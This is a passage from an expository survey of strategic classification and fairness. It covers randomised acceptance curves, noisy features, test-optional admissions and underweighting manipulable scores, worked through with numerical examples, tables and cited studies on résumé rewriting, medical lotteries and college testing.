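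More rounds also give unqualified people more chances to pass. If the cut-off is out of their reach, this does no harm. But if each rewrite gave an unqualified person's résumé an independent 1% chance of passing, 20 rewrites would give it an 18% chance of passing at least once.

### Tests on real résumés

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 résumés from the technology sector, half from project managers and half from designers. They counted people as qualified for a job if it matched their occupation. An open-source program scored each résumé by how closely its wording matched a job advertisement. They randomly gave half the candidates GPT-4o, which the employer also used, and gave the others a weaker model or none.

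| Job and group B's model | Qualified people accepted, one ticket | Two tickets | Gap between groups, one ticket | Two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager, none | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Project manager, GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Designer, none | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
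| Designer, GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | 0 points | 1 point |

The scheme helped most when B had no model at all. When B had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap was already small before the employer did anything. A good free tool can therefore remove much of the gap, although it could reopen if paid models became better than free ones again.

Even with two tickets, the employer rejected at least 62% of the qualified people for each job. Accuracy rose from 55% to 56% for the project-manager job and from 63% to 69% for the designer job when B had no model. Guessing would have been about 50% accurate. The scheme makes candidates' chances more equal, but it can't make a score based on matching words much better at identifying good candidates.

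The cut-off also rose, from 84.3 to 86.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, in a test where B's candidates and the employer used the same model. When the researchers reassigned the groups at random in every trial, the rise was smaller, from 85.3 to 85.8. They suggest that the cut-off depends on a few high-scoring unqualified résumés. If those belong to people who hadn't used a model, the employer's rewrite raises their scores and the cut-off has to rise too. In Hu and colleagues' example, a rise in the cut-off in response to subsidies makes them harmful, but here the rise was too small to cancel the benefits.

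The theory also assumes that a rewrite doesn't change the facts, but whether it does depends on the model's instructions. When Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to tailor a designer's résumé to a project-management job, it added experience with methods that weren't in the original. For the main experiment, they told the models not to add facts, and they found no invented ones in the samples they checked. An employer would need similar precautions, because invented experience could get an unqualified candidate accepted even if the candidate had been honest.

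## Randomising the decision

Separate cut-offs, fairness constraints and subsidies all leave people facing a cut-off, where a tiny gain in score can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. That jump makes gaming worthwhile. Braverman and Garg propose replacing it with a gradual increase. The decision-maker publishes an acceptance curve f(x), the probability of acceptance at each score x, and decides at random when that probability is between 0 and 1.

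### A curve too gentle to game

Nobody gains by adjusting if, for every pair of scores x and x′,

f(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′)

The left side is the extra chance of acceptance that comes from moving from x to x′. Acceptance is worth 1, so this is also what the move is worth. The right side is what the move costs. (Someone for whom the two are equal is assumed to stay put.)

Braverman and Garg's smallest example has two scores, 1 and 2, with half the population at each. Only people at 2 are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the decision-maker accepts only people who present a 2, everyone at 1 moves up and she accepts the whole population. There is no higher score to demand, so every fixed rule is right half the time. If she instead accepts everyone at 2 and each person at 1 with probability 0.5, moving up raises a person's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only equals the cost, so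 people at 1 stay there. She is then right about everyone at 2 and half of those at 1, for an accuracy of 75%.

Their Theorem 1 generalises part of this. It concerns efficiency, which is accuracy minus the costs qualified people incur by adjusting. If costs are never negative, moving to a less qualified score is free, and a direct move never costs more than the same move in stages, then some curve that gives nobody a reason to adjust is at least as efficient as any other rule.

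The proof replaces the money people spend to be accepted with a lower chance of acceptance. In the running example, group A has a published cut-off of 0.6. A member who starts with a score of 0.5 pays 0.5 to be accepted, leaving a payoff of 0.5. The decision-maker could instead tell this person to stay at 0.5 and accept them with probability 0.5, which gives them the same payoff without any spending. Making the same substitution for everyone in A gives an acceptance probability that rises linearly from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at 0.6.

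Nobody gains by moving under the new rule. If moving from x to x′ were worth its cost, a person at x could have done better under the old rule by going straight to the point that people at x′ chose. That is impossible, because the person at x was already getting the best payoff available under the old rule.

Efficiency cannot fall either. A qualified person's chance of acceptance drops by exactly what they used to spend, so the loss in accuracy and the saving cancel out. An unqualified person's chance also drops by what they used to spend, but this raises accuracy. In group A, randomising raises efficiency from 0.875 at the cut-off of 0.6 to 0.95. The error-free cut-off of 0.7 gives only 0.9, because qualified members spend so much to reach it.

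The cancellation requires qualified people's spending to count as much as errors, and Braverman and Garg note that the theorem fails if it counts for less. For group A alone, a decision-maker who cares only about errors should publish a cutoff of 0.7, which makes no errors, whereas the curve misclassifies 5% of the group. She would prefer the curve only if she gave spending more than half the weight of errors.

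A rule chosen purely for accuracy may also leave people bearing the cost of adjusting. In another of their examples, a third of the population has each of the scores 1, 2 and 3, and people at 2 and 3 are qualified. Moving between 1 and 2 is free, while reaching 3 costs 0.9 from either. The decision-maker accepts everyone at 3, nobody at 2 and a tenth of those at 1. People at 2 then move to 3 at a cost of 0.9, people at 1 stay where they are, and the decision-maker is right about 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the best fixed rule. The example is fragile, however. People at 1 and 2 can reach the same scores at the same costs, and they behave differently only because the model assumes that, among all moves that beat staying put, people choose the one most likely to get them accepted rather than the one with the highest payoff.

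### One curve for both groups

Theorem 1 is about a population with one cost function, but a curve that deters the low-cost group deters the high-cost group too.

In the running example, the curve from 0.4 to 0.6 rises by 5 per unit of score. This equals the cost per unit for members of A, so they gain nothing by moving. The cost for members of B is 10, so they have even less reason to move. Everyone therefore presents their original score, and people with the same original score have the same chance of acceptance. Under a cut-off of 0.65, a member of A who started at 0.46 was accepted and a member of B who started at 0.54 was not. Under the curve, their chances are 30% and 70%.

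| | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.7 | Curve from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people rejected (A, B) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 20% | 5%, 5% |
| Unqualified people accepted (A, B) | 20%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 5%, 5% |
| Average payoff of qualified people (A, B) | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Errors among all applicants, equal groups | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors among all applicants, A is 70% | 7% | 3% | 5% |

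The curve satisfies equalised odds, which no sensible cut-off could do here. With equal groups, it does so without losing accuracy. Nobody has a lower expected payoff than under either cut-off. Unqualified members of A are accepted less often than under the cut-off of 0.6, but they avoid the cost of adjusting their features, so their expected payoff is the same.

Randomising leaves two kinds of inequality. The first is in the cost of making acceptance certain, which can still be compared between groups even though social burden was defined for rules that accept or reject outright. Acceptance is certain from a score of 0.6, so the average cost for qualified people is 0.05 in A and 0.10 in B, the same as with a cut-off at 0.6. Nobody chooses to incur this cost, but it would still be twice as high for B. The second inequality arises if the groups' original scores differ, because the equal error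 rates depend on those scores being the same. A curve stops unequal costs from adding to differences between groups, but it doesn't reduce the differences that were already there.

Whether the decision-maker gives up accuracy depends on how far apart the costs are. Let r_A and r_B be the two groups' reaches. The curve needs a width of r_A. In its lower half, which is r_A/2 wide, unqualified people have an average chance of 1/4, so she wrongly accepts r_A/8 of each group. She wrongly rejects the same share in the upper half, for a total error rate of

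r_A/4

With equal groups, the best single cut-off has an error rate of

(r_A − r_B)/2

The curve is therefore more accurate when r_B is less than half of r_A, which means that B's costs are more than double A's. (This holds for reaches of up to 0.5. Beyond that, the cut-off that is perfect for A would be off the top of the scale.)

| B's cost per unit (A's is 5) | Best cut-off, equal groups | Best cut-off, A is 70% | Curve |
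|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 40 | 8.75% | 5.25% | 5% |
| Too high for anyone to adjust | 10% | 6% | 5% |

If A makes up 70% of the applicants, the curve has fewer errors than a single cut-off only when B's costs are more than six times A's. If either group makes up a quarter of the applicants or less, the curve never has fewer errors, because the cut-off can be fitted to the majority and its errors then affect few people. A decision-maker who counts only errors therefore has least reason to randomise when the high-cost group is a minority. If she also counted qualified people's spending, she would choose the curve even when A makes up 70%, because the curve's efficiency is 0.95 and no single cut-off gets above about 0.90.

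A rule that treats the groups alike is also not always the more efficient one. If B made up 90% of the applicants, a steeper curve from 0.45 to 0.55 would have an overall efficiency of 0.96. It would deter B from moving up, but everyone in A who starts between 0.35 and 0.55 would move up to 0.55, and 15% of A would be wrongly accepted.

### How gentle the curve has to be

When adjustment costs less, the curve has to be flatter, so it distinguishes less between people. If a unit of adjustment cost members of A only 2, the curve would have to run from 0.25 to 0.75 and would misclassify 12.5% of people. At a cost of 1, it would cover the whole scale and misclassify 25%. If adjustment were free, everyone would need the same chance of acceptance, so the score could not inform the decision.

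The decision-maker also has to know the costs. Suppose she publishes the curve from 0.4 to 0.6, but the cost per unit for members of A is really 4, not 5. Moving to 0.6 is now worthwhile for everyone in A who starts above 0.35. This modest mistake brings back all of the gaming, and she accepts 30% of A's unqualified members, as she would with a published cut-off of 0.6. B's members stay put, and her errors about them remain at 5%. Underestimating the cost does less harm. If it is really 5 and she uses a slope of 4, from 0.375 to 0.625, the error rate rises only from 5% to 6.25%. If costs vary within A, the lowest costs determine how gentle the slope must be.

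How the chance of acceptance varies with the score also matters. Many research funders already use partial lotteries, which fund the best proposals, reject the worst and give those in the middle equal chances. Using real peer-review scores, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that a one-point change in one reviewer's score could shift a proposal's chance of funding by more than 0.3 under such designs. They were concerned about arbitrary outcomes, but sudden jumps in the chance of acceptance also encourage gaming. If everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 in the running example had a 50% chance, members of A would move up to 0.4 or 0.6. The decision-maker would then misjudge 10% of each group, twice as many as with the curve.

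Goldberg and colleagues recommend a "Clipped Linear Lottery", in which an applicant's chance of acceptance rises in a straight line between a score that guarantees rejection and one that guarantees acceptance. The curve in the running example has the same shape. They shift the line up or down until the applicants' chances add up to the number of places. A college with room for 30% of its applicants would start the line at a score of 0.6, end it at 0.8, and admit 30% of each group. A published cut-off of 0.85 would fill the same number of places but admit 35% of A and 25% of B.

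### Choosing at random between whole classifiers

When people have many features, the decision-maker can randomise between classifiers that rely on different ones. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study a decision-maker who publishes a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one afresh for every case. The best such mixture can never be less accurate than the best single classifier, since using one classifier all the time is itself a mixture. They show that it can be strictly better because of three effects on people who could afford to game either of two classifiers, but perhaps not both:

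- Some game only one, and get in half the time where they would always have got in before.
- Some find that half a chance isn't worth the cost, and game neither.
- Some already satisfy one of the two, and don't find the other half of the chance worth paying for.

All three reduce gaming, but a mixture improves accuracy only if the people it deters from gaming are mostly unqualified. Geary and Gouk therefore look for classifiers that are accurate on unmanipulated data and hard to game when mixed.

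Experiments with simulated responses compared mixtures of two decision trees with the best single tree on three datasets, covering house prices, credit and card fraud. At the most favourable cost levels, the mixtures were 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate. There was no gain when gaming costs were very high or very low, and mixing more than two trees added little.

They also compared this with keeping a single tree secret. Secrecy worked at least as well at first, but on the fraud data its advantage disappeared once people had pooled 100 reported decisions, because they could work out which tree was in use. A mixture has no comparable secret to uncover, since even someone who knows the probabilities cannot know the next draw.

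Geary and Gouk assume that everyone has the same costs, but their finding about intermediate costs is a warning for cases where groups' costs differ. Suppose a college will judge applicants on either a test or an essay, chosen by coin toss, and that improving either one enough to pass costs 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. If the college used only the test, unqualified people in both groups would game it. With the coin toss, gaming costs a member of B 0.6 for half a chance or 1.2 for certainty, and neither is worthwhile. Certainty costs a member of A 0.8, which still leaves them ahead. The coin toss therefore deters only B, creating a difference between the groups that the test alone did not. As with the curve, the design has to start from A's costs.

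### Keeping the promise

A randomised rule works only if people believe that the decision-maker will follow it, but she has a reason to abandon it once everyone has left their scores unchanged. In the running example, she could then accept everyone at 0.5 or above, reject everyone else and make no errors. If applicants come to expect this, they will respond to a cut-off of 0.5, and she will accept 40% of A's unqualified members and 20% of B's.

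Braverman and Garg's Theorem 2 shows that if a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision-maker can always do better by departing from it after people have responded to it. At any score she leaves to chance, accepting everyone or rejecting everyone would be more accurate unless the people presenting that score are as likely to be qualified as not. But if they are evenly balanced at every such score, a fixed rule would be at least as accurate as the randomised one.

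A commitment to randomise must specify whether people see the result of the draw before they respond. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes between models in which people learn which classifier was drawn before responding and models in which they don't. The curve from 0.4 to 0.6 is equivalent to drawing a cut-off at random from that range. If people see the draw first, they respond to it as they would to any other cut-off, and on average 40% of A's unqualified members get in.

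For years, the Netherlands allocated medical school places through a national lottery that gave better odds to applicants with better school grades. According to Times Higher Education's *Star student challenges lottery* (1996), about 6,000 people a year were applying for 1,750 places, and applicants in the top grade band were three times as likely to get in as those in the bottom one. Erasmus University in Rotterdam tried to override the lottery by guaranteeing a place to a 17-year-old with a predicted average of 9.6 out of 10. The education minister questioned whether this was legitimate, and the university withdrew the offer when it faced legal action.

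The applicant drew a bad lottery number, and Tes' *Lottery costs top medical student university place* reports that this caused public outrage. Erasmus Magazine's *Selecting Med Students Proves Effective* recounts that from 2000, everyone with an average of 8.0 or more got in automatically. The government had adopted the lottery for reasons other than gaming, but the lottery came under the kind of pressure that Theorem 2 describes, because the university could see that an applicant was qualified and did not want to leave admission to chance. The reform also created a new cut-off at 8.0, which rewarded pupils just below it who could raise their average.

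A separate lottery operator ran the draw, not the university. A private lender or employer that ran its own draw would need to prove that the draw was fair. Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness. Some citizens' assemblies already choose their members in a live lottery, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes. Alternatively, the randomness could come from noisier features, and the decision-maker would then not need to promise a fair draw.

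A national lottery also solved a coordination problem. Suppose two colleges each use the curve from 0.4 to 0.6 and draw separately, and an applicant needs only one acceptance. Someone at 0.5 has a 75% chance of getting in somewhere. A member of A at 0.4 can therefore go from no chance to 75% at a cost of 0.5, which makes gaming worthwhile again. To prevent this, each college would have to accept only 29% of applicants at 0.5 instead of 50%, and the right figure would change whenever another college joined. Braverman and Garg add that one institution among many has little influence on how applicants behave. If the others randomise, it does best to use a fixed rule and rely on them to deter gaming.

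### Different outcomes for equal scores

The most obvious objection is that two people with the same score can get different decisions. Worse, the curve accepts a quarter of the unqualified people who score 0.45 and rejects a quarter of the qualified people who score 0.55. Braverman and Garg mention the law as one obstacle, since it may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

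The decision-maker can avoid much of this by waiting until all the scores are in and then picking a single cut-off at random between 0.4 and 0.6 for everyone. Each person's chances are the same as before, but people with equal scores get the same decision, and nobody is rejected while someone with a lower score is accepted. However, the share of applicants she accepts could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, which may suit a lender better than a college with a fixed number of places. Applicants in different years could also face different cut-offs.

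Some philosophers hold that fairness can require a lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on John Broome's theory of claims. A claim is a reason, such as need or merit, why a person is owed a good as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery overrides the other's claim. Broome argues that if equal claims call for equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance, so he favours lotteries weighted by the strength of people's claims.

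Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could let someone with a trivial claim beat someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues respond by confining the lottery to people near the cut-off, as the curve does. They tested this on Swiss data by giving assistance to the quarter of unemployed people a model ranked as most likely to stay out of work for a year. Without a lottery, the model was right about 63% of those it chose. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off reduced that share by only 0.8%.

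These arguments support the curve less well when the score is a perfect guide, as in the running example. Someone at 0.45 is certainly unqualified, so it is hard to see what claim they have to a place that someone at 0.55 might lose. The only justification for giving them a quarter of a chance is that it keeps others from gaming. The case for randomising is stronger when a score gives only the odds that a person is qualified, because people just above and just below a cut-off then have nearly equal claims. Jain and colleagues also limit their argument to scarce goods and exclude criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts.

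Another argument for randomising conflicts with the aim of deterring gaming. When many employers use the same screening software, a fixed rule can reject the same people everywhere, while separate lotteries would give them a real chance somewhere. If three employers used the curve, someone at 0.52 would have only a 6% chance of being rejected by all three. But repeated chances also made gaming worthwhile again in the case of the two colleges.

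Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, observes that deciding a case by flipping a coin is among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct, yet American judges tolerate or even encourage lotteries for military drafts and experimental welfare requirements. A published curve has one legal advantage over separate cut-offs, in that it does not depend on group membership.

The public may be harder to persuade of the case for randomising. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a survey of 358 American adults, who were shown pairs of ways to settle a case on which two equally good AI models disagree. They picked a random choice in 28% of the pairs that included one, and a human decision in 80% of the pairs that included that option. Respondents were more open to chance when the decision was about a reward than when it was about a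 punishment. The survey didn't mention gaming, so it doesn't show whether people would accept a lottery that spared them the effort and expense of competing.

Dutch experience suggests that some applicants benefit from chance. In *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*, Wouters, Croiset and colleagues (2018) describe how moving from the lottery to selection on personal qualities encouraged applicants to present themselves as they thought the schools wanted, and created a market for expensive training courses. The evidence that the courses work is inconclusive. The gain from selection was small. By one calculation, it raised the share of students who succeed from 81.3% to 83.1%, or about six more students at each school.

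*Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education* reports that inequality in admissions grew during the same change. Under full selection, applicants from the wealthiest tenth of households had 1.28 times the odds of admission of other applicants. If the others had a 50% chance, the wealthiest would have about 56%. The criteria changed along with the use of chance, so the figures don't isolate the effect of preparation, and a bias in the new criteria could produce the same gap. Mulder, Wouters and colleagues studied the transition in *Selection for health professions education leads to increased inequality of opportunity* and still concluded that a lottery is no solution. It can equalise the chances of those who apply, but it doesn't affect who applies or what grades they have.

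## Making the features noisier or withholding them

A randomised rule depends on the decision-maker keeping her promise to randomise, which she has a reason to break once people have responded. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest using noisier features to get the same effect. If scores are imprecise, a fixed cut-off leaves people near it unsure of the outcome, so the decision itself doesn't need to be random.

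### How noise replaces the promise

In the running example, suppose a testing agency measures each person's score with a random error, equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The decision-maker sees only the measured score and accepts everyone who measures 0.5 or more. People with an original score of 0.4 cannot pass, and people at 0.6 cannot fail. In between, the chance of passing rises in a straight line. This matches the acceptance curve from 0.4 to 0.6, so again nobody moves and the decision-maker misclassifies 5% of each group.

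The advantage over the curve appears after people have responded. Someone who measures 0.5 is equally likely to have started anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and so has an even chance of being qualified. People who measure higher are probably qualified and those who measure lower probably aren't, so the decision-maker has no better rule than the one she published. Publishing a different cut-off wouldn't help her either, because the noise makes the curve equally steep wherever she puts the cut-off.

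Noise can also replace the lottery in Braverman and Garg's two-score example. If half of the people at 1 show a 2 by chance, and everyone at 2 shows a 2, then accepting only those who show a 2 gives each person the same chance of acceptance as the randomised rule did, with the same accuracy.

People in this model can raise their expected score, but they can't control their luck on the day. Braverman and Garg give the example of the SAT, where the result depends partly on how well someone slept. Cramming raises the expected score without making the person more qualified.

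Noise of up to 0.05 either way would make the curve too steep to deter group A. With noise of up to 0.2, nobody would move, but she would misclassify 10% of each group instead of 5%.

The decision-maker must also be unable to remove the noise. If she held the exact scores and blurred them herself, she could look at the originals, and the problem of the promise would return. Averaging repeated measurements also reduces the noise. With three independent measurements, each with an error of up to 0.1, the average gives a curve whose steepest slope is about 11 per unit, more than the cost per unit in either group. A lender who sees a new score every month therefore has less noise to rely on than a college that sees one exam result.

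### Equal accuracy and better accuracy

Braverman and Garg prove two theorems about noise, using the bell-curve setting in which they showed (Theorem 3) that a single cut-off is less accurate for the smaller group. As before, t is the standard deviation of the original scores, which average 0, and d is the score from which a person is certain to be qualified. Raising a score by one point costs

1 / (√(2π) · σ_A) in group A

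1 / (√(2π) · σ_B) in group B

The measured score is the original score plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A larger σ means a lower adjustment cost, so σ_A is the larger of the two.

If the cut-off is 0, a person's chance of passing rises most steeply at an original score of 0, where the slope is 1/(√(2π) · σ). Adjusting is never worthwhile if this slope is no greater than the cost per point. Noise with σ at least as large as σ_A therefore deters group A, and it deters group B as well because B's costs are higher. Since nobody moves, someone who measures x is qualified with probability

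1/2 + [t² / (σ² + t²)] · x/2d

This is above one-half exactly when x is positive, so 0 is the decision-maker's best cut-off. Her accuracy is the same for both groups (Theorem 4), whatever their sizes:

1/2 + t² / [√(2π(σ² + t²)) · d]

These formulas are very close approximations when d is much larger than t and σ. The result extends to any number of groups if they have identical qualifications and the noise is wide enough for the group with the lowest cost of adjusting its features.

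Theorem 5 shows that equal accuracy across groups need not lower overall accuracy. In Braverman and Garg's example, the groups are equally large and adjustment costs ten times as much in B as in A. With σ_A = 1, σ_B = 0.1, noise of σ = 1 and t ≈ 2.26, the decision-maker's accuracy exceeds that of a coin toss by 0.823/d with noise and by 0.794/d without it.

The gains are small because d has to be large. If d is 20, accuracy is 54.1% with noise and 54.0% without, compared with 54.5% if nobody could game precise scores. The theorem establishes that noise can improve accuracy, but the example gives no reason to expect a large improvement. By the same formulas, noise helps only if B's costs are more than about four times A's. If they are double, noise lowers accuracy from 54.3% to 54.1%.

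Like the acceptance curve, noise has to be wider when features are easier to adjust and doesn't remove differences between the groups' original scores.

### Retakes and the best score

Anyone who can take a noisy test several times and submit the best result can avoid much of the noise. With errors of up to 0.1, an unqualified person at 0.45 has a 25% chance of passing on a single try and a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of passing at least once in three tries.

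Suppose members of A can take the test three times and members of B only once, and nobody adjusts their original score. The decision-maker then accepts 10.6% of A's unqualified members and rejects 0.6% of A's qualified ones. For B, both rates are 5%. The extra attempts restore part of the advantage that the noise was supposed to remove.

Extra tries also make preparation worthwhile again. A member of A who starts at 0.4 could raise their score to 0.485 at a cost of about 0.42. This gives them a 42% chance of passing with one try, which is no more than the cost, and an 81% chance with three.

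In *Best vs. All*, Kannan, Niu and colleagues (2021) ask whether colleges can avoid this by requiring applicants to report every score. In their model, fewer than half the students in each group are qualified, and a test passes qualified students and fails unqualified ones with probability α. Students in the better-off group can take it twice, and everyone else once. The college can't see which group an applicant belongs to. The table shows the error rates when α is 80%.

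| | B, one attempt | A, best score reported | A, all scores reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified students rejected | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Unqualified students accepted | 20% | 36% | 20% |

When students must report everything, only the first score affects the decision (Theorem 2). If the college accepted students who failed and then passed, everyone in A who failed would try again. One fail and one pass cancel out, so a student with that record is no more likely to be qualified than the average applicant, and the college would do better to reject them. Students who pass the first time are accepted whether or not they try again. The college therefore doesn't need to promise to ignore the second score, because ignoring it is already its best response.

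The theorem holds when the share of qualified students is between 1 − α and one-half. The college also gains from seeing all the scores (Theorems 3 and 5). If 40% of students are qualified and the groups are equally large, 73% of those it admits are qualified, compared with 68% when it sees only the best score. But the share of rejected students who are qualified rises from 10% to 14%. With more than two attempts, other equilibria can exist, but the college still prefers all of them to best-score reporting, and the groups' error rates are closer together.

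This remedy takes unusually little to carry out, but it rests on the generous assumptions that students can't hide a score and that an attempt costs them nothing if they can make one. The model also leaves out preparation, so a family that can't gain from a second official attempt could still pay for practice tests before the first. Policy has mostly moved the other way. Kannan and colleagues note that colleges used to receive every SAT score, but since 2008 applicants have been able to choose which to send. This favours the people who retake most. On the ACT, the other main US admissions test, those are students with highly educated parents.

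### Dropping a test

Braverman and Garg suggest that a policymaker could create noise by restricting the kinds of information the decision-maker sees. The most drastic restriction is to withhold a feature entirely. If a college never sees test scores, nobody gains by gaming them. But the college then has to rely on grades, essays and recommendations, which may be less informative about some groups than others.

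Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, study this problem. In their model, skill follows the same bell curve in both groups, and each feature measures it with some noise. The college knows each applicant's group and corrects for any feature that systematically understates one group's skill. It cannot correct for imprecision. When it knows little about an applicant, its best estimate stays close to the average, so even excellent applicants don't stand out. If skill has a standard deviation of 1, the college's estimates for a group have a standard deviation of

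√(P / (1 + P))

where P is the group's total precision, the sum over all features of 1 divided by the variance of the noise. A selective college admits people with high estimates, and the group with less precise features has fewer of them.

However, requiring a test limits access, because some students never take it and so can't apply. Garg and colleagues cite research by Joshua Hyman, who found that for every ten poor students who take the SAT or ACT and score well enough for college, another five would score well enough but take neither test.

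The table applies their formulas to a hypothetical college that can admit 10% of its applicants, half of whom are in group A and half in group B. The test has a precision of 1 for everyone, and the other features together have a precision of 2 for A and 0.5 for B. With perfect information, the college would admit 10% of each group.

| Policy | Share of A admitted | Share of B admitted | Average skill of those admitted |
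|---|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 11.3% | 8.7% | 1.44 |
| Test required, a third of B can't take it | 13.0% | 7.0% | 1.39 |
| Test required, half of B can't take it | 14.2% | 5.8% | 1.35 |
| No test | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.25 |

Dropping the test hurts B if two-thirds or more of its members can take it. If only half can, dropping the test slightly raises B's share of places but lowers the average skill of the class. If almost nobody in B could take it, dropping it would raise both.

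Garg and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general (Theorem 1). When everyone has access to the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from each group, and it increases B's share only if it narrows the relative gap in information (Theorem 2). In simulations based on application and transcript data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure of skill and fairness in some cases and worsened every measure in others.

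Competition between colleges complicates matters when students can choose whether to take a costly test. Suppose the college that everyone prefers requires a test and a less popular one doesn't. Middling students may skip the test and accept a guaranteed place at the less popular college, while some weaker students take it because they have no such place. The preferred college can then end up with a less skilled class than the other college.

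Nobody in this model can game a feature, so it leaves out the main argument for noise. It therefore understates the case for dropping a test that members of A can game easily. It may also understate the case against dropping it, since people can game the features that remain. Garg and colleagues cite a finding that the content of application essays is more closely related to household income than SAT scores are.

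The first row of the table suggests another remedy, which is to let everyone take the test. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) reports that before the pandemic, 25 US states required pupils to take the SAT or ACT to graduate from high school. It cites studies showing that such requirements increased college enrolment among low-income students. Universal testing removes the barrier to taking the test but doesn't affect the cost of preparing for it.

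### Why colleges made tests optional and then reversed course

By the 2021–22 admissions cycle, 95% of the colleges that accept the Common Application, a shared US application form, did not require test scores. Dessein and colleagues find this puzzling, because a college that sees a score can always ignore it. They cite their own proof that, under broad conditions, a college that can commit to how it will use scores gains nothing by making tests optional. This holds even when preparation costs differ between groups.

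The proposed explanation is social pressure. Suppose a college wants to admit good fencers with low scores, and the public objects. If the college promises to treat fencers who submit no score as if they had a very high one, no fencer will submit a score. The public then sees only the group's average score and no longer objects to particular students. This helps applicants whom the college favours more than the public does, and hurts those whom it favours less.

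The proof seems to contradict Braverman and Garg, who see a benefit in having less information. The difference is that a college that can commit to giving scores little weight has no need to hide them, while one that can't commit may do better if it never sees them. Dessein and colleagues also recognise this possibility, noting that applicants may not believe what a college says about the weight it gives to tests, and that making tests optional could be a credible way to show that the weight is low.

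However, making a test optional does not fully withhold its scores, because applicants submit them when they expect them to help. Those who can easily raise their scores therefore still have a reason to do so. For example, Leton (2026), in the Columbia Spectator report *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*, puts the median SAT score of students admitted to Columbia University at 1505 in 2019, when everyone had to submit one. In 2023, 61% of admitted students submitted scores, and their median was 1540. An applicant deciding whether to send a score would have had to compare it with the higher figure.

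Columbia announced in June 2026 that it would require test scores again from the 2027–28 cycle. The other seven universities in the highly selective Ivy League had already done so; Yale announced its decision in May. Columbia's faculty had found over several years that scores were a useful indicator of success, and Leton reports similar findings at Princeton, Cornell and Yale. The EDU Ledger's *Why Top Colleges Are Reversing Course on Test-Optional Admissions* (2026) also links the reversals to concerns about students' readiness for college.

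The University of California went furthest in withholding scores by ceasing to consider them at all. Daily Bruin's *UC's consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 of the university's science and engineering faculty signed a letter in May 2026 asking it to reconsider, because they were worried about students' preparation in mathematics, writing and verbal reasoning. In June, the university's admissions board agreed to revisit the question. A university task force had found in 2020 that scores predicted success better for under-represented groups than for others. In Garg and colleagues' model, groups like these can lose most when a college drops the test.

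This evidence shows that test scores give colleges information they would otherwise lack. It is much less informative about unequal costs, because a score can predict success well and still favour people who can raise it easily, as it does in the running example. Colleges, like lenders, also don't find out how the people they rejected would have done.

### Giving a manipulable feature less weight

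A college doesn't have to choose between using a score fully and ignoring it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to a score that people can game. Their decisions are a matter of degree, such as the size of a scholarship. The presented score is

x = η + mβγ

The decision-maker awards βx plus a constant, where x is the presented score and β is the weight given to it, and wants the award to match the original score η. The person's gaming ability is γ, and m measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general. People game more when β is larger.

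In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, and η and γ each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. With the best choice of constant, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is her loss from responding too weakly to real differences between people, and the second is her loss from gaming. The last column of the table also assumes, for illustration, that all the variation in gaming ability lies between two equally large groups, A and B. It shows the extra award a member of A receives over an equally good member of B, in standard deviations of the original score.

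| Policy | Weight β | Average squared error | Extra award for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Re-estimate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Assume that nobody games | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A decision-maker who ignores gaming does no better in this example than one who throws the score away. If she keeps updating the weight on new data, it settles at 0.68, which is the best use of the score given how people then behave. Frankel and Kartik prove (Proposition 2) that she should set the weight lower still. A small reduction from 0.68 barely affects how well she uses the information she has, but it noticeably reduces gaming and so gives her better information. Lowering the weight also helps B, because A's advantage is proportional to the square of the weight.

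Like the randomised rule, this requires her to commit in advance, because once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, she would prefer to use 0.74. Frankel and Kartik doubt that competing colleges would keep underweighting scores. A college that does so on its own has little effect on how much applicants prepare, and it makes worse decisions than its rivals. They suggest that admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more. Noise avoids this problem because every college has to work with the same imprecise score.

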